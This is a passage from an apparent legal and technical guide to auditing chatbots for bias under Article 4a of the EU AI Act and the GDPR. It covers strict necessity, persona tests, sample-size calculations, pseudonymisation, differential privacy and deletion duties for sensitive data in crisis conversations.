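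Totals can still reveal something about individuals. If a group has only three members and the program reports three suicidal crises, anyone who knows the members learns about their health. Two totals that are harmless separately can also reveal one person's result when combined. If one covers 400 people and the other covers all but one of them, subtracting the second from the first gives the missing person's result. Providers can set a minimum group size, limit the number of questions, or add small random errors to the totals.

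The evaluator also needs to know that the provider ran the right program on the right data. The evaluator can compare a digital fingerprint of the program before and after the run, and ask the provider to mix in invented conversations whose correct results only the evaluator knows. Neither check would reveal that the provider had removed embarrassing conversations beforehand. Embedded evaluators could help because they can inspect the software that selects the conversations without opening any conversations.

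Totals can show that a chatbot fails religious users more often, but not why. The provider's staff would have to read the failures and describe the pattern. The evaluator could then test that explanation independently by writing new messages with the same pattern.

Two organisations that each hold part of the information can use multi-party computation to calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. To count the members of a minority, for example, a program represents each member by the number 1, splits each 1 into two random-looking numbers, such as 58 and −57, and sends one to each of two computers. Each computer adds up the numbers it receives. Neither sum is informative alone, but adding the two gives the size of the group.

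*Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) applies the technique to recruitment. Job applicants give their sensitive data to a trusted third party rather than the hiring company, which makes it easier for them to refuse. The third party relies on their consent, so it does not need Article 4a, and condition (d) does not apply to it. It is less certain whether a provider that does rely on Article 4a may send out such fragments. The recipient cannot read them, but they may remain personal data if the organisations could reasonably put them back together.

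### Testing before release

Developers and evaluators do much of their safety testing before a model reaches the public. OpenAI reports in *strengthening safety with external testing* that outside organisations have tested early versions of its models since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even testing the final version before release is too late, because a model can cause harm while the company uses it internally.

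Article 2(8) excludes from the AI Act any research, testing or development of systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". This exempts developers from the Act's duties while they experiment, but taken literally, it also removes the permission, because Article 4a is part of the Act. The GDPR's ban still applies, because Article 2(8) requires developers to comply with other EU law while they test. The definition of a provider causes a similar difficulty, since a developer becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. The Act's rules on real-world testing refer to a "prospective provider", but Article 4a does not.

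For high-risk systems, the literal reading, that the permission begins only when a system goes on the market, cannot be right. Paragraph 1 permits checks of training, validation and testing data, and the Act defines testing data as data used to confirm a system's performance before it goes on the market. On the literal reading, providers could hardly ever use the permission for its stated purpose. That reading would also defeat the aim, stated in recital 9, of letting providers look for bias while they prepare to comply.

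Paragraph 2, on which providers of frontier models rely, is less clear about whether it applies before release. It is not linked to datasets that a developer uses before release, and it would still apply in many cases if it covered only models already on the market. However, it would be odd for the law to let a developer look for a dangerous bias only after exposing the public to it. Paragraph 2 also repeats the purpose and conditions of paragraph 1, which suggests that the legislator meant both to apply at the same stages. A court would probably accept this argument, but a developer that relies on it before release takes a legal risk that it would not face afterwards.

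Van Bekkum concluded that the old permission, Article 10(5), was meant for systems in development and did not allow providers to monitor a finished system for bias. By contrast, the new permission in paragraph 2 most clearly covers finished systems.

Before releasing a new model, a cautious developer can test it with invented users and use sensitive data only to audit the model already on the market. It can then turn what it learns from the audit into invented test messages for the new model. After release, it can check the new model on real conversations if that is still strictly necessary. Running old users' conversations through the unreleased model is still a test before release, so it does not avoid the problem. A developer that has to do this should record why it thinks Article 4a applies and identify a second exception in case it does not.

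The period "before release" can also end earlier than a company expects. The Act treats a model as on the market once the company first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. An early trial with a few European business customers may be enough. A company can also put an AI system into service through its own use of the system in the EU for its intended purpose. If a developer's staff in Dublin start using an assistant built on the new model for their daily work, the exclusion may no longer cover the assistant, even though the public has never seen it.

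### The date from which the permission applies

According to recital 9, the permission should apply "from the date of entry into application of that Regulation". "That Regulation" seems to be the AI Act, which began to apply in stages. Its opening chapter, which now contains Article 4a, has applied since 2 February 2025, but most of the Act has applied only since 2 August 2026. Article 4a entered into force on 27 July 2026.

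A company cannot use the permission to justify an audit from 2025 or the spring of 2026, because the permission did not yet exist. The only real doubt is whether it applied during the six days between 27 July and 2 August 2026. It has applied since then on any reading of the recital.

### Developers outside the EU

Many frontier models come from American or Chinese companies. The AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so a company in California can rely on Article 4a. It needs to do so only if the GDPR, which has its own rules on territorial reach, applies to its processing of the data.

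The GDPR applies to companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there (Article 3). A Californian company that offers a chatbot in France must therefore comply when it uses conversations from users in France, even if its servers and auditors are in California. The users' nationality is irrelevant. The GDPR also applies to data use connected with the activities of a company's EU office, wherever the people concerned live.

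The GDPR will normally not apply if the company audits only conversations with users in the United States and no EU office is involved. Such an audit can be a lawful way to look for a bias that is likely to be the same everywhere, but it will not show how the chatbot treats Roma users in Hungary or speakers of Turkish-influenced German. US law may also impose its own restrictions.

Corporate groups face another difficulty when the provider and the controller are different companies. Suppose an Irish subsidiary is the controller of European users' conversations, while its American parent is the provider because it develops the model and places it on the market. The GDPR treats them as separate organisations, so before the parent's auditors open any conversations, the group has to establish which company is relying on Article 4a and whether the other is its processor. It also has to comply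 with the GDPR's rules on sending personal data outside the EU, because Article 4a gives no exemption from them.

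## Showing that the data are strictly necessary

A provider or deployer that may rely on Article 4a must still show that it cannot audit for bias without sensitive data. The AI Act does not define "strictly necessary", so van Bekkum interprets it using the CJEU's judgments on the right to data protection. He argues that the old permission implemented Article 9 of the GDPR, which implements that right. The same reasoning applies to Article 4a, which kept the wording.

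### The test in the case law

In *Volker and Schecke* (2010), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reviewed EU rules that required each member state to publish the names of all farm subsidy recipients on a website, with the exact amounts. The CJEU accepted that this helped the public to monitor spending. But it found no evidence that the EU institutions had considered less intrusive ways of doing so, such as naming people only if they received aid often or in large amounts, so it declared the rules invalid as far as they applied to individuals.

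Several governments had objected that a partial list would mislead taxpayers, who would see only the "big" recipients, but the CJEU was not persuaded that it would give too inaccurate a picture. A less intrusive method can therefore rule out a more intrusive one even if it provides less information, as long as it still contributes effectively to the aim. An auditor cannot justify reading real conversations merely because they are more informative than invented ones.

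In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the whole of a directive that made telecoms companies record who contacted whom, when and from where, and keep the records for six months to two years. The records were useful for investigating serious crime, which the court called an extremely important aim, but it held that even such an aim does not by itself make a measure necessary. The directive covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no link to any crime. It did not limit retention to data from a particular period, area or circle of suspects, or set objective limits on how many people could access the data. A provider that keeps every conversation because any of them might reveal a bias has the same problem of indiscriminate retention.

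Both judgments were about legislation. More recent cases on police data concern the duties of the organisation collecting the data. Bulgarian police wanted to take biometric and genetic data from a woman accused of a crime, under a law that did not oblige them to check whether this was strictly necessary. A court in Sofia asked whether it could make the check for them. In November 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union answered that the Sofia court could not, because the authority collecting the data must itself verify and demonstrate the necessity. It also confirmed that "strictly necessary" is a more demanding standard than "necessary".

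The CJEU went further in *Comdribus* (C-371/24), a case about a climate activist who refused to let the Paris police take his fingerprints and photograph. The Court's *Monthly Case Law Digest March 2026* (2026) explains that police may not collect such data systematically from everyone they reasonably suspect of an offence. National law must define the specific purposes of collection precisely enough, and the police must assess in each case whether collection is strictly necessary for those purposes.

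These cases need care because they apply a separate directive on police data. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) has observed that the directive's rules on sensitive data and those of the GDPR "are not equivalent". The directive allows the use of sensitive data where strictly necessary, while the GDPR starts from a general ban. But the legislator chose the directive's phrase for Article 4a, so a court would probably give it a similar meaning there.

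Under the case law, an auditor needs a precisely defined aim, a method that can achieve it, and evidence that no less intrusive method would work. For example, the aim could be to find out whether, when users write about suicide in German, the chatbot gives unsafe advice more often to Muslim users than to non-religious users, and to change the model if the difference is two percentage points or more. "We want to make our chatbot fair" is not precise enough. Van Bekkum warns that providers may find this part of the test hard, because measuring a bias is more exact than preventing discrimination.

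### When other data are good enough

Condition (a) applies the last part of the test to the choice of data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) allows an organisation to use sensitive data only if no other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", would be effective enough. The word "including" means that these two are only examples, so ordinary personal data, such as a user's language setting in the app, are also "other data".

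An organisation can meet condition (a) and still fail the test of strict necessity. Suppose that only real conversations would reveal a certain bias, and that 2,000 would be enough. A provider that reads 50,000 is using the right kind of data, but far more of it than it needs.

Papageorgiou suggests comparing methods by their intrusiveness, effectiveness and reasonableness. Intrusiveness depends on the amount and type of data and the risk of misuse. An alternative has to be comparably effective, which auditors may show by theoretical argument, by experiment or both. It also has to be reasonable, so auditors do not have to use a method that is illegal, practically impossible or prohibitively expensive. A small company might be able to argue that it cannot afford a year-long study with volunteers. The developer of a frontier model could hardly argue this about a persona test, which costs little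 more than the computing time.

Auditors do not have to test an alternative that plainly cannot work. If they suspect that a voice assistant misunderstands people with a rare speech impairment, they can explain without an experiment why typed messages would not reveal the problem. But they should think about alternatives early. In *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations*, Ruohonen (2024) infers from the old version of condition (a) that developers should already consider alternatives while training a system. If a developer waits until after release and then claims to need sensitive data because it has no time to write synthetic tests, it has created that need itself.

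The results of the less intrusive tests also affect whether the audit may go further. If a persona test clearly shows that the chatbot gives worse advice to users who mention Islam, the auditors have detected the bias. They can try to correct it and repeat the test, and may never need to read a real conversation. If the persona test shows no bias and there is no other sign of a problem, they have little reason to open the logs. The case for using real data is strongest when a test result is unclear, or when complaints point to a bias that tests with invented users have not reproduced.

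### Persona tests and synthetic conversations

Persona tests, in which auditors vary the attributes of invented users, should normally come first. They can isolate the effect of one attribute. If two messages differ only in a mention of prayer, a consistent difference in the replies must be due to that mention. But persona tests can miss a bias that depends on how real users write. An auditor who adds "I am Muslim" to a standard message is still using the auditor's own phrasing. A real user might never state a religion, and might describe despair through a proverb that the auditor has never heard.

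Recent studies suggest that auditors should not assume the failure rate in a persona test matches the rate among real users. In the 2025 test of medical advice, changing the prompt often reduced GPT-4o's bias. A company's chatbot normally runs with instructions that users do not see, so a persona test without them may miss biases that customers encounter or find biases that the instructions would have prevented.

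That study, the 2025 test on gastroenterology and the 2026 test on dizziness all gave models written clinical cases. Such tests can show that a patient's stated background changes a model's advice, but not how often this happens to patients who describe their own symptoms, leave things out and reveal their background only several messages into the conversation.

The choice of task also affects how much bias an audit finds. In the 2024 ChatGPT name study, harmful gender stereotypes were far more common in stories written by an older model than in replies to random real prompts. An auditor who tested only those stories would have had a poor estimate of the bias in ordinary use.

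Synthetic conversations can include some of the context that a single message lacks. Clinicians might write twenty-message exchanges in which a user hints at a crisis, changes the subject and comes back to it. A language model can then produce thousands of variations, but its invented users may be more coherent and explicit than people in distress. If it is related to the model under test, both may also miss the same signs of distress. Speakers of the relevant dialect or members of the religious community can check whether the messages sound real without revealing anything about their own health.

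A set of difficult conversations is useful for comparing two versions of a model, but not for estimating how often users encounter a failure. OpenAI's 91% score for an updated GPT-5 model on such a set therefore does not mean the model fails 9% of users in crisis. Most real conversations are easier than those in the test, and some may be difficult in ways the test's writers did not foresee.

A program can also generate more faithful synthetic data by reproducing the statistical patterns of real records. Van Bekkum points out that the program needs a representative sample of real data to learn from. If that sample is sensitive, the provider may still need the permission to create the synthetic data. This can still be the less intrusive choice, because a small team can process the sample once, delete it and give the other auditors only the synthetic version. The provider has to check that the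 program has not copied real records and that the synthetic data still include the kinds of unusual messages in which the bias appears.

Persona tests and synthetic conversations can prove that a bias exists, but they are poor evidence of how common it is and cannot prove that there is none. An auditor arguing that these methods are not effective enough should have more specific evidence than this general weakness. For example, a failure that several users have reported, but that a serious attempt with invented messages did not reproduce, would be convincing.

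### Anonymised data, totals and volunteers

The next possibility is anonymised data from real users. But the details that identify a user may be the ones the audit needs. To anonymise a message about a crisis, a provider may have to remove the town, the family history and an unusual turn of phrase, and that phrase may be why the chatbot misinterpreted the message.

Totals avoid this problem but can hide a higher failure rate in a small group. Suppose the chatbot gives unsafe advice in 4% of crises among members of a religious minority and 2% among everyone else. In a region where the minority makes up 10% of users in crisis, the overall rate is 2.2%. In a region where none of the users belong to the minority, it is 2.0%. The auditors would need about 80,000 crisis conversations from each region to detect this difference reliably, and even then something else that differs between the regions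 might be the cause.

Volunteers can state their own religion or ethnic origin and agree to let auditors read their conversations. Their answers are likely to be more accurate than an auditor's guesses, though ethnicity is hard to define. Van Bekkum describes a long debate about whether people should report their own ethnicity or researchers should apply fixed criteria, and considers both approaches compatible with human rights. Volunteers can also act out scenarios the auditors give them, which produces natural language without anyone having to be in danger.

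Volunteers may differ from other users. People who distrust technology companies, or fear that relatives will find out about an illness, are less likely to take part, and volunteers may delete their most painful conversations before sharing the rest. They also write differently when they know that somebody will read their conversations. There are also too few volunteers to study rare events. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which would be about 15 people among 10,000 volunteers.

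### A small sample of real conversations

If none of these methods is effective, the auditors can turn to real conversations, starting with a small sample in which they label each user's group and whether the reply was safe. This is the most direct evidence of how the chatbot treats its users, but it also leaves out people who gave up on the chatbot after a bad answer. Nor does it explain the differences it reveals. If religious users receive unsafe advice more often, the reason may be their religious language, or they may write more often about family conflicts that the chatbot handles badly.

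The auditors can investigate the cause without reading more real conversations. They can write pairs of invented messages, one with religious language and one about a family conflict, and see which leads to unsafe advice. A small real sample combined with a large persona test may replace a very large real sample.

Auditors could also add an invented mention of religion to real crisis messages and have the chatbot answer them again, much as the ChatGPT name study did with first names. The messages would still be health data unless they were truly anonymous, but the auditors would not have to record anybody's faith. This method finds bias caused by the added mention, but not bias caused by how religious users phrase their messages.

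### How many conversations are enough

Van Bekkum notes that a provider can often use a subsample in place of its full dataset, and that statisticians find the smallest adequate size by power analysis. For the comparison of Muslim and non-religious users, suppose the auditors expect unsafe advice in 4% of crisis conversations in one group and 2% in the other. The standard formula for the number of conversations in each group is:

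n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 0.04 and 0.02. The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the groups do not differ. The figure 0.84 gives the audit 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The first bracket squared is 7.84, the second bracket is 0.058, and the squared difference between the rates is 0.0004, so the audit needs about 1,140 conversations per group.

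| Failure rates in the two groups | Group labels that are wrong | Conversations needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 4% and 2% | None | About 1,140 |
| 4% and 2% | 10% in each group | About 1,780 |
| 4% and 2% | 20% in each group | About 3,160 |
| 3% and 2% | None | About 3,820 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | None | About 23,500 |

The auditors should normally sample only one conversation per user, because the formula assumes that the conversations are independent of one another, and conversations with the same user are not.

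The GDPR's principle of data minimisation requires organisations to use no more personal data than they need for their purpose. A calculation like this gives the auditors a sample size they can defend. It also requires them to decide in advance how small a difference would matter, because detecting a difference of one percentage point instead of two more than triples the sample needed. A persona test can help them estimate how large the difference might be.

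A sample can also be too small to be lawful. With only 100 conversations per group, the auditors would have roughly a one in eight chance of detecting a difference between rates of 4% and 2%. They would have read 200 people's messages about suicide with little prospect of finding that difference. A method so unlikely to achieve its aim is hard to call suitable, let alone strictly necessary.

The auditors can often stop before they label the full number of conversations, for example by working in batches and ending the audit if the first half already shows a large difference. Each additional look at the results adds another chance of a false alarm, so they have to set a stricter threshold beforehand.

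### Rare failures

Rare failures make real data both more tempting to use and harder to justify. If the chatbot gives unsafe advice in 0.2% of crises in one group and 0.1% in the other, the auditors would need about 47,000 conversations in total to detect the difference. That difference would mean 1,000 additional unsafe replies per million crises in the first group, so the harm may be serious enough to investigate. But the auditors could invent 47,000 conversations without intruding on anybody.

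Crises are rare too. If OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of users per week holds for a group, a provider would have to search the conversations of about 760,000 of its members to find 1,140 with explicit signs of suicidal planning. If the group makes up 5% of all users, the search would cover about 15 million people. A program can do most of the searching, but that is still processing of personal data. An auditor who reports only the 2,280 conversations the team will read omits the search, which is the larger intrusion.

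Some providers already use a program to detect crises, for example to show users a helpline number. Auditing only the conversations it flagged would greatly reduce the number to search. But if the chatbot relies on the same program to decide when to respond carefully, the unflagged conversations will include many of the chatbot's worst failures. If the program misses crises more often in one group, the audit may find no bias. The auditors could add a modest random sample of unflagged conversations, or select some using a broader list of warning signs.

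### Guessed attributes

Papageorgiou argues that when auditors do not know their users' religion or ethnic origin, guessing it is often more intrusive than asking. Guessing requires additional data, such as names and places, and still produces the sensitive attribute. People also have less control over a guess than over an answer they give themselves.

Wrong guesses also increase the sample size needed. If 10% of the labels are wrong in each of two equally large groups, the apparent failure rates move closer together, from 4% and 2% to 3.8% and 2.2%. The number of conversations needed per group then rises from about 1,140 to 1,780, so the auditors have to read about 1,280 more conversations in all.

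The effect is much worse when one group is small. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of users in crisis, and a program correctly labels 90% of its members but wrongly includes 10% of everyone else. Among every 1,000 such users, it labels 45 members correctly and 95 other people wrongly, so only about a third of the people it labels as members belong to the minority. The apparent failure rates are then about 2.6% and 2.0%, and the audit needs almost 9,000 conversations per group. Asking a smaller number of volunteers about their religion may be more accurate and less intrusive.

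Auditors do not always need to know a user's actual religion, because a chatbot can respond only to what it has access to, such as the current message, earlier conversations and account details. If they suspect that an open mention of Islam causes the failure, they can compare conversations with and without such a mention, whether or not every writer is Muslim. Labels recording these mentions are still sensitive data, but auditors can create them without names or addresses. If they suspect that dialect or indirect phrasing is the cause, labelling only open mentions would leave out the people most likely to be affected, so they need a better source of labels.

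### How the argument fails

If a provider's aim is as vague as "monitor fairness across all protected groups", nobody can calculate how many conversations the audit needs or decide whether a persona test would have been enough. A frontier model has so many uses that its provider may be inclined to describe the audit in general terms. It is safer to define several narrow audits, each with its own suspected bias, groups and sample size, and to start with the ones where the possible harm is greatest.

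Keeping whole logs in case somebody later suspects a bias is the kind of general retention that the CJEU rejected in *Digital Rights Ireland*. A provider may have other lawful reasons to store conversations, such as letting users return to them, but that does not make it strictly necessary to label all of them by religion in advance. Van Bekkum adds that the longer a provider keeps sensitive data, the greater the risk of a breach. Ruohonen concludes that a company would violate both the AI Act and the GDPR if it collected sensitive data to correct a bias in recruitment and then used them for marketing.

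The argument also fails if the provider has no record of the alternatives it tried. In *Volker and Schecke*, the EU institutions lost largely because nothing showed that they had considered a less intrusive form of publication. The Bulgarian case suggests that a provider cannot leave the assessment to a court or regulator afterwards. If the provider runs a persona test only after an authority starts asking questions, the test may show that real data were necessary, but not that the provider had checked beforehand.

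Finally, Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data for "bias detection and correction", so an audit needs a realistic plan for correcting what it finds. A company that has already decided not to change its chatbot, whatever the result, has no good reason to find out which of its suicidal users are Muslim. A provider can correct bias by retraining the model, changing its instructions or adding a safeguard. A deployer usually cannot retrain a licensed model, but it can change its own instructions, send certain conversations to a human adviser or stop using the chatbot for that purpose. Finding no bias does not make an audit unlawful.

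## Meeting the safeguards

A provider that can show why it needs sensitive data must still meet four conditions in Article 4a on how it handles the data: (b) on re-use and privacy techniques, (c) on access, (e) on deletion and (f) on records. Condition (f) comes first, because the audit team should record its reasons for needing the data before anyone reads a conversation.

### The record of reasons

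Article 30 of the GDPR already requires companies to keep a record of how they use personal data, including the purposes, the kinds of data, the recipients and the planned deletion dates. Under condition (f), the record must also explain why sensitive data were strictly necessary to detect and correct the bias, and why other data could not achieve this. Van Bekkum concludes that the record should also state the exact purpose and explain why the chosen method is the least intrusive.

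For an audit of German-language conversations about suicide, with invented facts, the entry might read:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether the chatbot gives unsafe advice more often to Muslim than to non-religious users, and correct any difference of two percentage points or more |
| Legal grounds | Article 6(1)(f) GDPR (legitimate interests); Article 9(2)(g) GDPR with Article 4a(2) AI Act |
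| Data | 2,280 conversations, one per user, labelled by religion and by safety of the reply; a program searches eight weeks of conversations to find them |
| Why strictly necessary | Fourteen users reported unsafe replies to religious phrasing; a test with 20,000 invented messages did not reproduce the failure |
| Why other data would not do | Anonymisation would remove the phrasing at issue; too few volunteers have written about suicide |
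| Access and security | Six named auditors on a separate system; coded records; no outside recipients |
| Deletion | When a repeat test confirms the correction, or on 30 June 2027, whichever comes first |

A single entry for "all fairness testing" of a frontier model would be a warning sign to a regulator, as would an entry that mentions 2,280 conversations when the audit folder contains 50,000.

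### The impact assessment

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any large-scale use of sensitive data. In it, the provider describes what it will do, explains why this is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to people and the measures against them. The search for the 2,280 conversations also counts towards the scale, so the provider of a frontier model should assume it needs an assessment.

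The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) offer some support by analogy, as they state that an assessment is likely to be mandatory when very large online platforms identify systemic risks. If a high risk remains despite the safeguards, Article 36 of the GDPR requires the provider to consult the data protection authority before processing the data.

The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, has separate headings for sensitive data, storage limits, AI training and the opinions of the people concerned. An audit team could easily overlook those opinions. For the audit above, the team could ask a Muslim counselling service how its users would feel about strangers reading such messages.

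The assessment should also cover how users learn about the audit. Users can object if the provider relies on legitimate interests, and van Bekkum warns that too many objections could make the data unrepresentative. But hiding the audit to avoid objections breaches the GDPR's transparency rules.

### Keeping audit data out of other uses

Condition (b) requires technical limits on re-use, so a policy telling staff not to re-use the data is not enough. At a company with a frontier model, the most tempting re-use is training, because real conversations with expert ratings of the replies make good training material. Automated systems may collect this data from shared storage without anyone deciding that they should.

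Advertising and account enforcement are more dangerous for users. An advertiser could exploit a label that marks someone as religious and possibly suicidal. If the team that blocks accounts obtained the same labels, users might lose access because of data the company collected to protect them from unequal treatment.

The audit team can work on a separate system that releases only totals approved by a second person. The team can attach labels to random audit numbers instead of account numbers, and tag the files so that training software rejects them. It should also check the default settings of its testing software, which may copy every prompt and reply to a results page that the whole company can open.

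The team can test whether the limits work by adding a few invented conversations with unusual phrases and later searching the company's training data for those phrases. A user may also expose a breach by requesting a copy of their data and finding a religious label in a marketing profile.

An auditor may come across a user in immediate danger. Helping that person is a separate purpose with its own legal grounds, and the team should agree beforehand whom to alert.

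### Codes, separate storage and secure computation

Condition (b) also requires state-of-the-art privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and account numbers with codes and keeping the key elsewhere. The team can store the conversations under one set of codes and the users' religion under another, while someone outside the team holds the key linking the two. Raters then do not see the religious labels, so their prejudices are less likely to affect the result. A program joins the two files only to count the failures.

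The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 01/2025* treat pseudonymisation as useful for accuracy, purpose limitation and fairness as well as confidentiality, according to European Law Blog's *The EDPB 01/2025 Guidelines on Pseudonymisation*. The board was still working on them at the time of the December 2025 meeting described in its *Report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026).

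Replacing identifiers with codes does little to disguise the text of a conversation. In its consultation draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the EDPB expects AI agents to make it quicker and cheaper to identify people from the details they mention. Coded conversations therefore remain sensitive data.

The coded data is still personal data when a hired testing firm receives it without the key. The CJEU ruled in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. But the EDPB takes the view that if data is personal for a client, it is also personal for its processor. The firm is therefore handling personal data if the provider can identify the users.

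In a secure processing environment, approved programs run on the data and staff see only the output. Within one company, this is usually simpler than the multi-party computation described earlier. The EDPB's 2026 guidelines on scientific research list such environments among suitable safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*. A bias audit may not be scientific research, but the list is a fair indication of what regulators expect.

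### Access and logs

Under condition (c), the provider must control and document access to the data and limit it to authorised people with a duty of confidentiality. In a company with thousands of staff, default permissions are often the main weakness. Engineers who maintain a storage system can usually open whatever is in it, unless the audit team encrypts the data with a key the engineers do not have.

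The company's own AI agents need the same restrictions. An agent that searches internal files is not a "person" and cannot take on a duty of confidentiality. Auditors can use a language model to rate replies, but it should run inside the audit system and send no data outside it.

The access log should show who opened which record, when and for what task, without copying its contents. A log entry that connects an account number with a search for suicidal Muslim users would itself contain sensitive data. Someone outside the team should check the log for shared passwords, bulk downloads, unexplained gaps and people who have left the project but kept their access.

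If an unauthorised person gains access to the data, the company normally has 72 hours from discovering the breach to notify the data protection authority under the GDPR. It must also tell the users if the risk to them is high, as it almost always is when the data reveal both religion and suicidal thoughts.

### Publishing the results

Everyone in this audit's sample has written about suicide. A reader who works out from the published totals that a neighbour was in the sample therefore learns this about the neighbour, whatever the table shows about the replies. The EDPB calls this membership inference. It also gives the example of a histogram of diagnoses by sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Someone who knows that a person is included may be able to work out that person's diagnosis from the histogram. The audit report should not break its results down by town and age.

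Differential privacy offers more systematic protection. A program adds random noise to each total so that the published figure would be almost as likely if any one person's data were missing. Lowering a parameter called epsilon adds more noise and strengthens the protection.

Suppose the auditors find 46 unsafe replies among 1,140 Muslim users (4.0%) and 23 among 1,140 non-religious users (2.0%). With an epsilon of 0.5, the program draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, which gives a number between −6 and 6 about 95% of the time. The published counts might be 49 (4.3%) and 21 (1.8%), and the difference would still be clear. Including or leaving out any one user changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^0.5, about 1.65.

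The same noise would make a count for a group of 20 users almost useless. Each further total about the same people also weakens the protection. After ten such totals, the epsilons add up to 5, and the factor could be as high as 148.

The EDPB proposes a similar comparison for deciding whether results are anonymous. It involves producing the results again without one person's records and checking whether they still support the same conclusion about that person. A reader of the published rates might conclude that a Muslim friend is more likely to receive unsafe advice. The reader could draw that conclusion whether or not the friend was in the sample, so it does not make the rates personal data.

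### Deletion and the next version of the model

Condition (e) requires the provider to delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Changing the model does not by itself correct the bias, so before deleting the data the provider may run the same conversations through the new version to check that the correction worked. If the audit finds no bias, the provider has nothing to correct and should delete the data without waiting for the retention period to end.

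This creates a problem for developers who release a new version every few months, because a bias can return in a later version. Keeping one sample would let them compare versions directly and would intrude on fewer people's privacy. With four releases a year, drawing a new sample of 2,280 conversations for each release would involve 9,120 users instead of 2,280.

The argument is reasonable but hard to reconcile with the words "whichever comes first". Van Bekkum thought the old rule let a provider keep the data for another compatible purpose. That follows from the GDPR's general rule on storage, but condition (e) contains no exception for compatible purposes. The new purpose would also need its own exception to the ban on using sensitive data. Providers should therefore not keep real conversations as a permanent test set.

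The provider can keep what it learned from the messages in the audit sample. If the chatbot misunderstood phrases about being with God, members of the religious community can write 500 new messages with similar phrases, and the provider can test every later version on them. If a version fails or new complaints arrive, the provider can consider a new audit with a new sample.

The case is harder when earlier releases have shown that a certain bias tends to return after retraining. The provider could decide before the audit to consider the bias corrected only if the next release also passes, and set a six-month retention period. This seems defensible once, but if the provider extends the period at every release, it has created the permanent test set that condition (e) rules out.

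Even anonymising the conversations needs an exception to the ban. The EDPB presumes that the exception for the original project also covers anonymisation if it is part of the same activity and serves the same purposes. Article 4a can therefore cover anonymising the results of a bias audit, but not anonymising conversations to build a general safety test.

The EDPB's draft sets three criteria. Data are safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer something specific and meaningful about that person. Failing a criterion does not settle the matter but calls for further analysis. The full text of a crisis conversation is nearly always unique, so it fails the first criterion. If even one person in the set remains identifiable, the whole set counts as personal data unless the provider handles the anonymous part separately. Mistakes can be expensive: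 Italy fined the company IQVIA €7 million over supposedly anonymised data, as reported by Hennis (2026), in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*

The Code of Practice seems to pull in the opposite direction. Its signatories promise to keep descriptions of their model evaluations, including the results, for at least ten years after a model's release, and documentation on serious incidents for at least five. But a description of an evaluation does not have to include the conversations, so a provider can usually comply with both:

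| Material | May the provider keep it after correcting the bias? |
|---|---|
| Audit copies of real conversations, and the model's new replies to them | No |
| Religious labels and the key to the codes | No |
| Test plan, program code and sample-size calculation | Yes |
| Totals for each group | Yes, if they are truly anonymous |
| Invented messages based on the failures | Yes, if no real person is recognisable |
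| Record of reasons and notes on how the team anonymised the results | Yes |
| Access logs | Yes, for a limited period and without the contents of conversations |

The original conversations can normally stay in the users' own chat histories. But if the audit uncovers evidence of a serious incident, such as a conversation that preceded a suicide, investigators may need the conversation itself. Article 4a does not allow the provider to keep it for that purpose, so the provider needs another legal ground.

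Leftover copies are the most common sign that deletion has failed. They may be in backups, a rater's spreadsheet or a file of model replies that quote the user. Searching the company's systems for the audit codes after the deletion date will find many of them.

### When the model itself contains the data

Engineers often correct a model by training it on examples of good behaviour. Here, they might take the messages that the chatbot misunderstood, write better replies and train the model on both. This can be lawful if invented examples would not work. But the model may memorise the messages, especially if the engineers repeat a small set many times. If it does, the data will remain in the model even after the provider deletes every file. If the model later repeated a passage to another user, the provider would also have broken condition (d), which keeps the data from other parties.

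Engineers who know the pattern behind a failure can usually train on invented messages or change the chatbot's instructions. If they have to use real messages, they can remove identifying details and limit how often each message is repeated in training. They can also train with differential privacy, which caps the influence of each example and adds noise. The noise tends to reduce accuracy most for rare kinds of message, and the failure the engineers are trying to correct may involve those messages.

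Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, whether the corrected model counts as anonymous depends on how likely it is to repeat those messages, so the provider should test whether the model leaks them. The provider can compare the result with the result for similar messages that were not used in training.

If the model reproduces real messages, a filter on its replies makes disclosure less likely but does not delete anything. It is more reliable to return to the version saved before the correction and retrain it on invented messages. According to the opinion, data protection authorities can order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to erase the dataset or even the model, if that is proportionate.

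The EDPB followed the opinion with two drafts in July 2026. In the draft on anonymisation, it mentions attacks that extract data from supposedly anonymous models. It adds that a model fails the third criterion if someone can give it known facts about a person and obtain new ones, provided the answer depends on that person's data and could affect their rights or interests. The draft on web scraping builds on the opinion's treatment of legitimate interests, and the EDPB stressed that there is "no general exemption" from Article 9, according to Europrivacy's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI*.

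The consultation on both drafts closed on 30 October 2026. Until the EDPB gives more specific guidance, providers have to decide for themselves how the opinion applies to training that corrects a bias. They should not rely on British guidance for this. The UK regulator published expectations for model developers in October, but Jameson notes in *Mind the gap* that they differ from the EDPB's on sensitive data.

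### Supervision and fines

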